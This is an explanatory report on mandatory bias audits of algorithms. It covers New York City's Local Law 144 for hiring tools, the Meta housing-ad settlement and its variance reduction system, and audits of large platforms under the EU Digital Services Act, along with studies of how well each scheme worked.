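In July 2023, New York City became the first place to require employers to obtain independent bias audits of their hiring software. Private firms do the audits and each employer publishes its own results, so the scheme is very different from what Bone and colleagues want, which is a standard audit carried out at many companies. But researchers and state officials have studied it more closely than any other compulsory scheme for algorithms, so it offers the best evidence so far of what employers and auditors do under such a law.

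### What the law requires

The city council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021. It left the detailed rules and the enforcement to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which took public comments twice and postponed the start twice. The law applies to jobs based in the city, including remote jobs that report to an office there. An employer or employment agency may use a covered tool only if it:

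- has had an independent auditor test the tool for disparate impact within the past year
- publishes a summary of the audit on its website
- tells candidates that it will use the tool

Most applicants have no right to opt out of the tool and can avoid it only by not applying. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the notice must also inform candidates of a right to "opt out", but *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) explains that the employer has to say how to request a human decision only if it must offer one anyway, for example to accommodate a disability.

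The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The audit does not have to cover age, disability or pregnancy, so it would not test for the age discrimination that Mobley alleges against Workday. The auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. This can hide a large gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The published impact ratio for women would be 0.48 / 0.52 = 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.06 / 0.14 = 0.43.

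The penalty for a violation is between $500 and $1,500 a day. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, calculate a maximum of $547,500 a year but add that the law does not specify whether to count violations by tool, by applicant or by job posting. If each applicant counted as a separate violation, an employer that screened 1,000 people in a day without an audit could owe $1.5 million.

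Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.2 complies if it publishes that figure and meets the law's other requirements. An employer that uses an unaudited tool breaks the law even if the tool treats everyone equally. Neither the employer nor the vendor has to fix a tool after a bad result. A tool with a ratio of 0.2 might well violate federal or city discrimination law, but other agencies enforce those laws.

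The council relied on publicity. In theory, applicants would avoid employers with biased tools, and employers would demand fairer tools from vendors to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. For this to work, employers with biased tools have to publish their audits, and applicants have to find and understand them.

### How the final rules narrowed the law

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Groves and colleagues knew of no tool on the market that fully replaces human judgement in hiring, so the law's reach depends on what "substantially assist" means. Under the department's final rules, a tool does this only if the employer:

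- relies on its output alone,
- gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or
- uses its output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

Two employers can therefore use the same tool in almost the same way and have different duties. An employer that gives the tool's score 51% of the weight and a recruiter's rating 49% needs an audit, but one that weighs the two equally does not, because the score doesn't outweigh every other criterion. Yet if the second employer's recruiters give nearly every applicant seven out of ten, the tool's score still decides who advances.

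Groves and colleagues point out that the law's definition of machine learning excludes a model whose weights a person has set by hand, even if that person chose them in order to discriminate.

Groves and colleagues attribute the narrow definition to industry lobbying and report that most companies came to consider their tools exempt. Their study is based on interviews with 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. The interviewees had first-hand knowledge of the scheme, but not every firm that had published an audit agreed to take part, and interviews with 17 people cannot establish what share of all companies claimed an exemption.

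The law also imposes duties only on employers and employment agencies, not vendors, mainly because the city has no authority over software companies based elsewhere. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that they had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, and the law does not require vendors to help. The interviewees also disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor, since the law requires little more than that the auditor have no financial stake in the tool or the employer.

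### Why a missing audit does not prove a violation

Wright and colleagues tested whether a determined applicant could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list of mostly companies that hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to lower-paid work. They had told the students to record anything that might count, so they checked everything the students found.

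Only 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice about their use of a tool. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. Eleven employers had posted both.

The study does not show that the roughly 95% of employers with no audit on their websites were breaking the law. Such an employer may not use a hiring tool of this kind, or may give the tool too little weight for the law to apply. It may also be in violation because it has never heard of the law, is still looking for an auditor, has decided to withhold a bad result, or has put the report where nobody can find it. An employer can also send its notice by email or post, where the students would not have seen it.

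Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An outsider can count the employers that have visibly complied but cannot tell how many of the others were required to. To tell whether a bank with no audit on its website should have posted one, an applicant would need to know whether the bank uses a tool, how the tool works, and how much weight recruiters give its score. Restaurant grades do not have this problem where posting is compulsory, because anyone can recognize a restaurant. A diner who sees no grade card in an established restaurant's window has good reason to complain.

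The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. That fits the interviewees' impression that most companies considered themselves exempt, although the employers that replied may not be typical. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool.

Applicants may not see an audit even if it is published. Employers put their reports in page footers, FAQs and drop-down menus, among privacy notices and diversity statements. Students often gave up their search after clicking through an average of 17 pages for a notice and 19 for an audit. The reports they found did not explain their figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

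### Who publishes, and who keeps quiet

The 18 employers posted 13 different reports, since some had posted the same report as their vendor. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for a legally required audit and then refused to post it.

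Wright and colleagues think selective publication is a likely explanation, though they cannot prove it from their data. They know of one employer that, before their study began, had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8. The employer did not reply when they asked why, and it may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

An employer with a bad result has a strong incentive to hide it. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 complies with Local Law 144 but gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit, which could cost the employer far more than the city's fines. An employer that publishes nothing risks a fine of up to $1,500 a day, but only if the department finds out that it uses a covered tool. Employers whose ratios are all above 0.8 risk much less by publishing. No federal agency has promised to protect employers from liability for what they disclose in these audits.

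The law sets no pass mark, but nine of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed described the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that they still had to address to satisfy their clients. Some employers may therefore have asked vendors to fix tools before an audit, which would be a benefit that does not appear in any published report. Others may have kept looking for data or definitions that produced a better figure.

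### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick and colleagues, is the largest study of the reports. They spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. The reports came from 31 organisations, including some vendors, and covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500. The researchers probably missed some reports, because the city keeps no central collection and employers often replace last year's report with this year's at the same web address.

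In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The earlier study by Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were that low, but it counted individual ratios, not audits with at least one low ratio. Its 13 reports had about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios fell below 0.8 at random, about half of all reports of that length would contain at least one.

Some low ratios will be due to chance, especially in small groups, so the 53% does not mean that half of the tools discriminate. Gerchick and colleagues separated the results by sex, by race and by the two combined, and found a low ratio in 23% of these sets. None of those were sets by sex alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a nonwhite group had passed at less than four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. The rest followed no clear pattern.

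Auditors also made mistakes, or at least disagreed, about a fairly simple formula. Each group's selection rate should be divided by that of the most selected group, so no impact ratio should be higher than 1. Yet 54% of the audits reported at least one that was, which means the auditor had used a different comparison. For example, if three groups have selection rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the lowest group's ratio should be 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. An auditor who compares every group with the middle one would report 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and the tool would appear to meet the four-fifths rule.

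The data used in an audit can be a bigger problem than the calculations. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, and 16% used "test data", which the rules allow when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. The researchers could not identify the data used in the remaining 9%. The rules define test data only as data that do not come from real use. Some auditors generated random numbers by computer and treated them as the tool's scores. Random scores favour a group only by chance, so an audit based on them would not detect even severe discrimination by the tool. In another audit, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

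Even when an audit uses real records, an applicant may learn little from it about the employer she is applying to. The rules let auditors combine data from many employers that use the same tool, and few reports give each employer's share. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports posted by different companies. They think the airline JetBlue, the drug company Pfizer, the bank Citizens and the retailer Burlington probably all published figures from the same analyses of HireVue's tools. Combining data makes the figures less vulnerable to chance. But if one employer sets a much higher cut-off than the others and rejects far more women, the combined ratio may hardly change.

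Some vendors and auditors nevertheless described the results in sweeping terms. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of people in each group. A dashboard for another tool showed every result in green, meaning "clear", although the audit had used only test data. BABL AI, the firm whose staff wrote the 14 criteria for audits under this law, reported that a tool had "passed" even though the sex or race of most of the applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which the firm had failed anything, which may reflect clients' choices about which audits to publish as much as the firm's standards.

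### Applicants whose sex or race is unknown

In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. In several, applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. Employers generally have to ask applicants for these details, and many decline. Auditors must report how many applicants have missing information but leave them out of the impact ratios, so the published ratios cover only those who answered.

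Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference the missing applicants could make. They take one group at a time and assume that everyone with missing information belongs to it. If all of these people were rejected, the group's selection rate is as low as it can be, and if all of them were selected, it is as high as it can be:

people known to be selected / (known applicants + missing applicants) ≤ selection rate ≤ (people known to be selected + missing applicants) / (known applicants + missing applicants)

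They then divide both limits by the rate of the most selected group, which they hold fixed.

Suppose that 100 women apply and the tool selects 40, while the selection rate for men is 0.5. The published impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Another 30 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women, the limits are:

- none of the 30 selected: 40 / 130 = 0.31, and 0.31 / 0.5 gives an impact ratio of 0.62
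- all of the 30 selected: 70 / 130 = 0.54, and 0.54 / 0.5 gives an impact ratio of 1.08

The audit reports that the tool just meets the four-fifths rule, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.62, a serious gap, to 1.08, which would mean the tool favours women. This uncertainty is separate from chance, so testing more people would not reduce it if the same share declined to answer.

When the researchers applied this method to the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. They accept that this assumption is extreme, since the people who decline to answer are unlikely to all belong to one group. So they repeated the calculation assuming that the missing applicants were divided between groups in the same proportions as the known ones. In the example, if 100 men also applied, 15 of the 30 would be women and the range would narrow to between 0.70 and 0.96. Under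 this assumption, 28% of the ratios in the audits had a lower limit below 0.8.

Both figures show how many audits cannot rule out a violation of the four-fifths rule, not how many tools break it. The lower figure still assumes that every missing member of the group was rejected, which is also unlikely. But the higher figure may be more plausible for small groups than it sounds. If an audit includes only five Native Hawaiian applicants and 200 people of unknown race, the ratio could change greatly if even a handful of the 200 are Native Hawaiian.

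Employers know whether applicants advanced, even applicants whose sex or race is unknown. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to publish the selection rate of these applicants and a range for each impact ratio. If applicants who declined to answer did much worse than everyone else, a regulator would have reason to ask who they were.

### How the city enforced the law

For the first two years, the department mostly waited for complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), the commissioner at the time, told the city council that her department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. It had consulted the city's technology office on the rules and met with auditors, businesses and civil rights groups. She said it had received few complaints and would continue its "education-first approach".

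A low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers are obeying this law, because applicants can seldom see a violation and those who tried to complain might not have got through. When the New York State Comptroller's office, which audits public bodies, made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 information line, 75% never reached the department that enforces the law, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller was told to take her complaint to the employer it was about.

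The Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, covered the law's first two years and found the city's enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies posted the results. The department might have cleared some of these after investigating. In its own review, it had not used its written procedure or asked the technology office for help.

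The department also chose the easiest companies to check. Timko and Schmidt explain that it took the 32 from Cornell University's and the American Civil Liberties Union's published lists of employers with audits. Reviewing those companies could reveal bad audits, but not employers that had used a tool without an audit or kept an unfavourable audit secret.

Sources disagree on whether the department may investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no power to do so. According to Timko and Schmidt, the state auditors concluded that it may but rarely does. The auditors' reading seems more likely to be right, because the department attributed its reliance on complaints to a lack of resources.

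In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of audits, and more interviews and demonstrations of tools. But it would not study why complaints were so rare, create a process for finding unreported violations, or commit to investigating every violation the auditors had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings. The city's promises may take time to have an effect. City & State (2026) reported that progress was still modest three years after a state review of the city's own AI tools.

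The studies and these two accounts of the state's audit mention no fine under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no enforcement action. Timko and Schmidt refer to rare enforcement actions that the department did not follow up, but name no employer or penalty.

The department changed course in 2026. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, had run consumer protection at the FTC, where he was known for aggressive enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), written after his first ten months, reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new division for research and data analysis. The law firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools, pricing software and customer service chatbots. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) notes that Levine's plan for AI emphasises enforcing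 existing laws. It is too early to tell how much of this effort will go into hiring tools, since he has also prioritised personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

### What stricter enforcement would leave unchanged

A well-staffed department could fix several of these problems without changing the law. It could find some employers that wrongly claim to be exempt by asking how their recruiters use scores. It could also insist that employers renew their audits. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023, only 13 of which had a counterpart from 2024. And it could demand details that employers must already publish, such as the date they first used the tool, which was missing from 86% of the audits.

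The department could fix other faults by rewriting its own rules. In those rules, it decided that a tool with half the weight does not "substantially assist" a decision, and that auditors should compare scores at the median. It could also forbid auditors from using random numbers and require them to show the results at the cut-off each employer uses. Employers would probably oppose a wider definition of "substantially assist", as they did the first time.

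But even perfect enforcement of better rules would not stop an employer from using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.4. The council would have to change that, and it could do so by setting a minimum ratio. However, this would give employers and auditors the same reason restaurant inspectors had in San Diego to nudge results above the minimum, and it would make an employer with a bad result even keener to hide it. It would be safer to treat a low ratio as a reason for the city's Commission on Human Rights, which enforces its discrimination law, to ask the employer to justify the tool.

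That would work only if the city saw the bad results. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers file an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency publish all the audits in one place and keep the old ones available. These changes would make it harder to hide a report, and researchers could compare tools and years without hundreds of hours of searching. But they would not end null compliance if employers could still decide that their own tools were exempt. The council could require every employer that scores or ranks applicants with software to register the tool, whatever weight it gives the score, and to explain any claim that it needs no audit.

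### Whether hiring has become fairer

No study has shown that Local Law 144 reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues argue that the law's design prevents outside researchers from finding out whether it did, because they do not know which employers use covered tools or what the unpublished audits contain.

Gerchick and colleagues compared the 13 pairs of reports from 2023 and 2024 but could not tell whether the tools had improved. Some of the later reports seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones. Others used new data without indicating whether the vendor had changed the tool, so a better ratio might reflect different applicants or employers.

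Selective publication could also create a false appearance of improvement. Suppose 20 employers publish audits in the first year, and five of them report ratios below 0.8. If lawyers persuade those five to publish nothing the following year, every remaining audit will show a ratio of at least 0.8, even though no employer has changed its tool.

Local Law 144 seems to have changed how at least one employer hires. The company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools to fill jobs in New York City, though it still used them elsewhere. New and Castro had predicted that some companies would respond to special rules this way. Whether the change helped applicants depends on how the company's recruiters compare with its software, which the law does not require anyone to measure.

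The company itself could find out by comparing each group's selection rates before and after it stopped using the tool in New York City. It presumably still uses the tool to fill similar jobs in other cities, so it could compare those rates too. With records from several such employers, a regulator could begin to estimate whether the law had made hiring fairer or had only shifted decisions to people whom nobody audits.

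## Audits imposed on online platforms

Two schemes for online platforms have more force than New York's law, which lets an employer keep using a hiring tool whatever the audit finds. In 2022 a court settlement required Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to meet numerical targets for who sees housing advertisements. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to hire an independent auditor every year, and the European Commission can fine platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

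### The case over Facebook's housing advertisements

The advertiser chooses who may see an advertisement on Facebook, and Facebook's algorithm then selects which of those people do see it. Either step can leave out a protected group. A landlord might choose every adult in a city, but if the algorithm predicts that white users are more likely to click, it may show the advertisement mostly to them. The news organisation ProPublica cites research that found this kind of effect in job advertisements, where the number of women who saw an opening for a janitor depended partly on how Facebook interpreted the advertisement's picture and text.

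After the US housing department investigated, the Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids housing discrimination. The complaint covered both ad targeting and ad delivery. Advertisers had been able to exclude users based on protected traits, according to NAR Focus' *Meta Implements New Housing Ads Platform After DOJ Fair Housing Settlement* (2023). They could also use the "Special Ad Audience" tool to reach people who resembled their existing customers. The Justice Department alleged that Facebook's delivery algorithm also relied partly on protected traits.

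A court approved a settlement within a week. Under the terms listed in the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Meta had to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing, offer housing advertisers no targeting options related to protected traits, and build a system to reduce disparities in delivery. It also paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed. That sum was trivial for Meta, so the main burden was building the new system under court supervision.

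### How Meta's system adjusts the audience

The settlement compares an advertisement's eligible audience with its actual audience. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's choices and has seen any advertisement on Meta in the past 30 days. The actual audience is those who see this one. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain that the comparison counts impressions, meaning the number of times Meta shows an advertisement, rather than people. The gap between the two audiences is called the variance:

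variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |group's share of eligible impressions − group's share of actual impressions|

Suppose men and women each account for half of the eligible impressions, but a housing ad gets 40% of its impressions from men and 60% from women. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. To match the eligible audience, Meta would have to move 10% of the ad's impressions from women to men.

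Meta's Variance Reduction System does this by changing bids. Whenever a user is about to see an advertisement, Meta holds an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. The highest total value wins:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score

Suppose an advertiser bids $2 to show a housing advertisement to a man who has a 3% chance of clicking on it, and the advertisement's quality score is 0.01. Its total value is 2 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.07, so it loses to a shoe advertisement with a value of 0.08. If too few men are getting the housing advertisement, the system can multiply the bid by 1.5. The total value then rises to 3 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.10, and the housing advertisement wins.

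Users tell Meta their sex but not their race, so Meta estimates race from surnames and postal codes. The part of the system that adjusts the bids receives only the advertisement's overall variance and a statistical summary of the user, not that user's race or sex.

### The targets and the reviewer

Meta and the Justice Department agreed in January 2023 on how many housing advertisements had to stay within each limit:

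| Limit on variance | Advertisements with at least 300 impressions | Advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Meta narrowly met the targets for race. The outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, reported that in a period beginning in September, 81.3% of advertisements with at least 300 impressions were within the 10% limit and 58.8% were within the 5% limit.

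The 10% limit is looser than the four-fifths rule. In the example with a variance of 10%, men got 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 of their eligible share and women got 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, so the equivalent of the impact ratio is 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.67, which is below four-fifths. The limit protects small groups even less. If Black users account for 12% of eligible impressions but only 2% of actual ones, the variance can still be 10%, even though they see the advertisement at about 15% of the rate for everyone else.

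Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid for its work, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse the number of eligible and actual impressions from each group for every housing advertisement, and Guidehouse recalculated the variance. This could catch errors in Meta's arithmetic but not in the figures Meta supplied. Imana and colleagues point out that the reviewer had no access to Meta's internal data, ran no test advertisements and received no information on costs.

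### Whether advertisers and users gained

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside, using only the tools available to any advertiser. They ran each advertisement twice, once labelled as housing, which switches the system on, and once without the label. Unlabelled housing advertisements would have broken Meta's rules, so they used six non-housing advertisements, including one for a hair product stereotypically associated with Black women and one for golf, associated with white men. Each advertisement ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The researchers built balanced audiences of 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records and made 36 comparisons, half on race and half on sex.

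The system worked as the settlement intended, reducing the variance by race from above 10% in all 18 comparisons to below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex needed little correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons without the system.

The researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the advertisements run with the system on. This may make those advertisements look closer to the target than they were. But the system made the audiences for very different advertisements, such as those for hair products and golf, more similar.

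With the system on, an advertisement reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons using the hair advertisement, both groups being compared saw it less. Researchers call this levelling down, because the gap closes without either group gaining. A landlord with a fixed budget therefore reaches fewer people, and some who would have seen the advertisement for a flat do not.

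The settlement permits this because it counts impressions rather than people. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, an advertisement has no variance by sex when 100 men see it once each and one woman sees it 100 times. The targets also count every advertisement equally, however many impressions it has. In a sample of 32,867 political advertisements, the 19% with the most impressions accounted for 79% of the total. If housing advertisements are similar, Meta could have met the 81% target for race with only the smaller advertisements, leaving out most of what users see. The researchers did not find that Meta had done this, and Guidehouse could have checked by comparing the number of impressions for advertisements that met the limits and those that did not.

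Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They split the $20 into four budgets of $5, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and ran a separate campaign for each. This generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. The loss of reach therefore comes from Meta's design, and fairness does not require it. A landlord could not use this method because the settlement bars targeting by race, but Meta could use it on the landlord's behalf. However, giving each race its own budget might raise a disparate treatment problem, which Meta may have designed its less direct method to avoid.

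Meta had also volunteered to use the system for job and credit advertisements, where no target applied. Without a label, 60% to 65% of the hair advertisement's impressions went to Black users. The share was 55% to 60% when the researchers labelled it as a job or credit advertisement, and 43% to 44% when they labelled it as housing. They tested only one advertisement this way, on three audiences, but the result suggests that Meta's voluntary version changed delivery much less than the court-supervised housing version.

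Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, written for the research group Upturn, proposes a different remedy. Platforms would ask users which advertisements for economic opportunities they want to see instead of guessing what is relevant to them. A woman looking for work as a mechanic could then ask to see advertisements for those jobs, regardless of what other women click on.

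### After the settlement's term ended

The Justice Department said the court's oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended it, Meta no longer has to meet the targets or pay a reviewer. An extension seems unlikely because the Justice Department had by then turned against disparate impact.

It is unclear whether Meta still runs the Variance Reduction System. In August 2026 its policies still required advertisers to label housing, job and credit advertisements, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. But the label also restricts how advertisers can target people, so Meta could keep requiring it and switch the system off. Without new reports from a reviewer, outsiders would have to repeat the paired tests to find out.

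### European rulings on job advertisements

The campaign group Global Witness investigated job advertisements on Facebook in the Netherlands and five other countries and found that who saw them often followed gender stereotypes. Global Witness and a Dutch foundation took the matter to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body. In February 2025 the institute ruled that Facebook had discriminated by showing "typically female professions" mainly to women, and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent this, as Dotto (2025) reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*.

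The legal commentary site MediaLaws explains that the central issue in the case was indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. So the complainants did not need to show that Meta wanted to keep women away from certain jobs.

In October 2025, France's Defender of Rights, an independent public watchdog, similarly found that Facebook's system treated users differently based on their sex. It recommended that Meta ensure its job advertisements did not discriminate. Meta rejected the ruling, according to LexisNexis' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*.

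Neither body can fine a company. The Dutch institute's rulings are not legally binding, though complainants can use them as evidence in court. It is unclear whether Meta has changed how it delivers job advertisements in either country. Meta already had software in the United States that measured who saw job advertisements and adjusted the bids, so it would be hard for the company to argue that monitoring is impossible.

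### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act applies to all online platforms in the EU, but only those with more than 45 million monthly users there need a yearly audit. Article 37 requires the platform to pay for the audit, as Google (2025) explains in its response to its own audit. The platform also chooses the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, although the Act forbids fees that depend on the result. The auditor has the right to access all relevant data.

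For each duty in the Act, the auditor gives one of three opinions:

- **Positive:** the platform complied.
- **Positive with comments:** the platform complied, but the auditor recommends improvements.
- **Negative:** the platform did not comply.

An auditor who lacks evidence may decline to give an opinion. The auditor also gives an overall opinion, which can be negative if the platform fails even one duty. If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor must recommend ways to comply, and the platform must publish a report on what it did about those recommendations.

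Platforms published the first audits in late 2024. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 of the 19 reports as negative. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) puts the share at 84%, or 16 of 19, apparently because it treats two reports as having no overall opinion. In the second round, in late 2025, 19 of 23 reports were negative. The pornography site Stripchat got the only fully positive report, Snapchat got a positive one with comments, and the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

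These totals make the audits seem harsher than they were. KPMG, one of the auditors, reports that 11% of the opinions on individual duties were negative in the first round and 6% in the second. Meta (2024) announced that over 90% of the conclusions in its first audit showed full compliance.

The fall in the share of negative opinions from 11% to 6% may partly reflect auditors declining to give opinions. KPMG seems to exclude the duties on which auditors gave no opinion, because its shares add up to 100% without them. If an auditor passes a platform on 80 duties and fails it on 20, 20% of the opinions are negative. If the auditor declines to judge ten of those 20 duties the following year and nothing else changes, the negative share falls to 10 out of 90, or 11%, even though the platform has not improved.

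Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that the accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19 audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. Their industry group advised auditors that, in many cases, they should not give an opinion on duties the European Commission was already investigating. FTI Consulting, the auditor of X (formerly Twitter), did not follow this advice. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, content moderation and advertising contributed to risks for society, and was the only auditor to give a negative opinion on those duties. X did not carry out FTI's recommendations and hired BDO, a member of the industry group, for the second round. BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation.

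Platforms do not always replace an auditor that criticises them. In the third round, still incomplete on 1 December 2026, FTI found for the second year running that Pornhub was failing to protect minors, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026).

### Whether the auditors looked for discrimination

The Act imposes two duties on platforms that give auditors reason to check for discrimination. Platforms must assess the risks that their services pose to fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. They also must not use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, health or sexual orientation, to profile people for targeted advertisements. Sex and age do not count as sensitive data here, so the ban would not cover the job advertisements in the Dutch and French cases.

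*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) examined how the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok dealt with the ban on using sensitive data to target advertisements. YouTube's auditor noted that advertisers could not select sensitive categories. Facebook and Instagram's auditor pointed to contracts that made advertisers responsible for the data they used. TikTok's auditor tested whether the platform blocked advertisements containing forbidden keywords.

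None of these checks shows who saw the advertisements. An advertiser who cannot select "Muslim" might reach much the same audience by choosing people interested in Ramadan recipes. The algorithm might also find that audience by learning who clicks. An auditor could test for this by running paired advertisements, as Imana and colleagues did.

The auditors also disclaimed responsibility for the algorithms. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) quotes EY's report on YouTube, in which EY warned that algorithms may introduce their programmers' biases and declined to give any assurance on the algorithms' "design, operation, and monitoring". KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's of LinkedIn contain similar statements. Holznagel also found that most auditors checked whether the platform had a procedure for assessing risks to society but seldom asked whether the assessment's conclusions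 were right.

Neither study describes an audit that compared how a platform's algorithms treated different groups. Solarova and colleagues read only four reports, and both studies used the published versions, so a confidential annex could contain such a comparison. But an auditor who had made one would have had little reason to state that it offered no opinion on how the algorithms operate.

Even simple product testing was limited. EY confirmed that Facebook and Instagram users could easily select a feed that did not rely on profiling. Campaigners had complained that the choice did not last, which an auditor could have found in a few minutes by using the app on a phone. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court agreed that Meta had broken the Act by failing to preserve users' choice when they reopened the app or moved to another section (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users'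 right*).

Part of the problem is that the platforms defined their own duties. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law, and its audit report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. For example, the Act bans advertising based on profiling to users a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. The audit accepted users' stated age as the test, so a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult.

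A platform could also get a worse result because its auditor was open about what it could not verify. TikTok's auditor said it could not verify how changes to users' settings had affected recommendations over the whole year. YouTube's auditor said it had validated how the platform distinguishes minors from adults, but published no accuracy figures. Solarova and colleagues observe that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor acknowledged such limits, while YouTube received positive ones based on unsupported claims.

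### What the Commission has done with the audits

The Commission and national regulators used the first reports to compile a list of the most prominent and recurrent risks on large platforms, according to *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025). Cases in which an audit led to a penalty are harder to find. By January 2026 the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations, according to KPMG. Two of the investigations had ended with binding promises from the platform and one with a fine.

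The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. It had opened the investigation two years earlier, before any platform had published an audit. It has since fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million in a case about illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products, but neither fine concerned discrimination.

The Commission sometimes had to assess compliance without an auditor's opinion. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta had made it too hard for users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, and for researchers to get data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). In its first audit of Facebook, EY had declined to give an opinion on these and several other duties because the Commission was investigating.

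Holznagel argues that nothing in the Act lets auditors skip a duty for this reason. The auditors say they do so because the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects they also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. In December 2025 he wrote that the Commission had not yet formally addressed the practice, which left auditors free to continue it.

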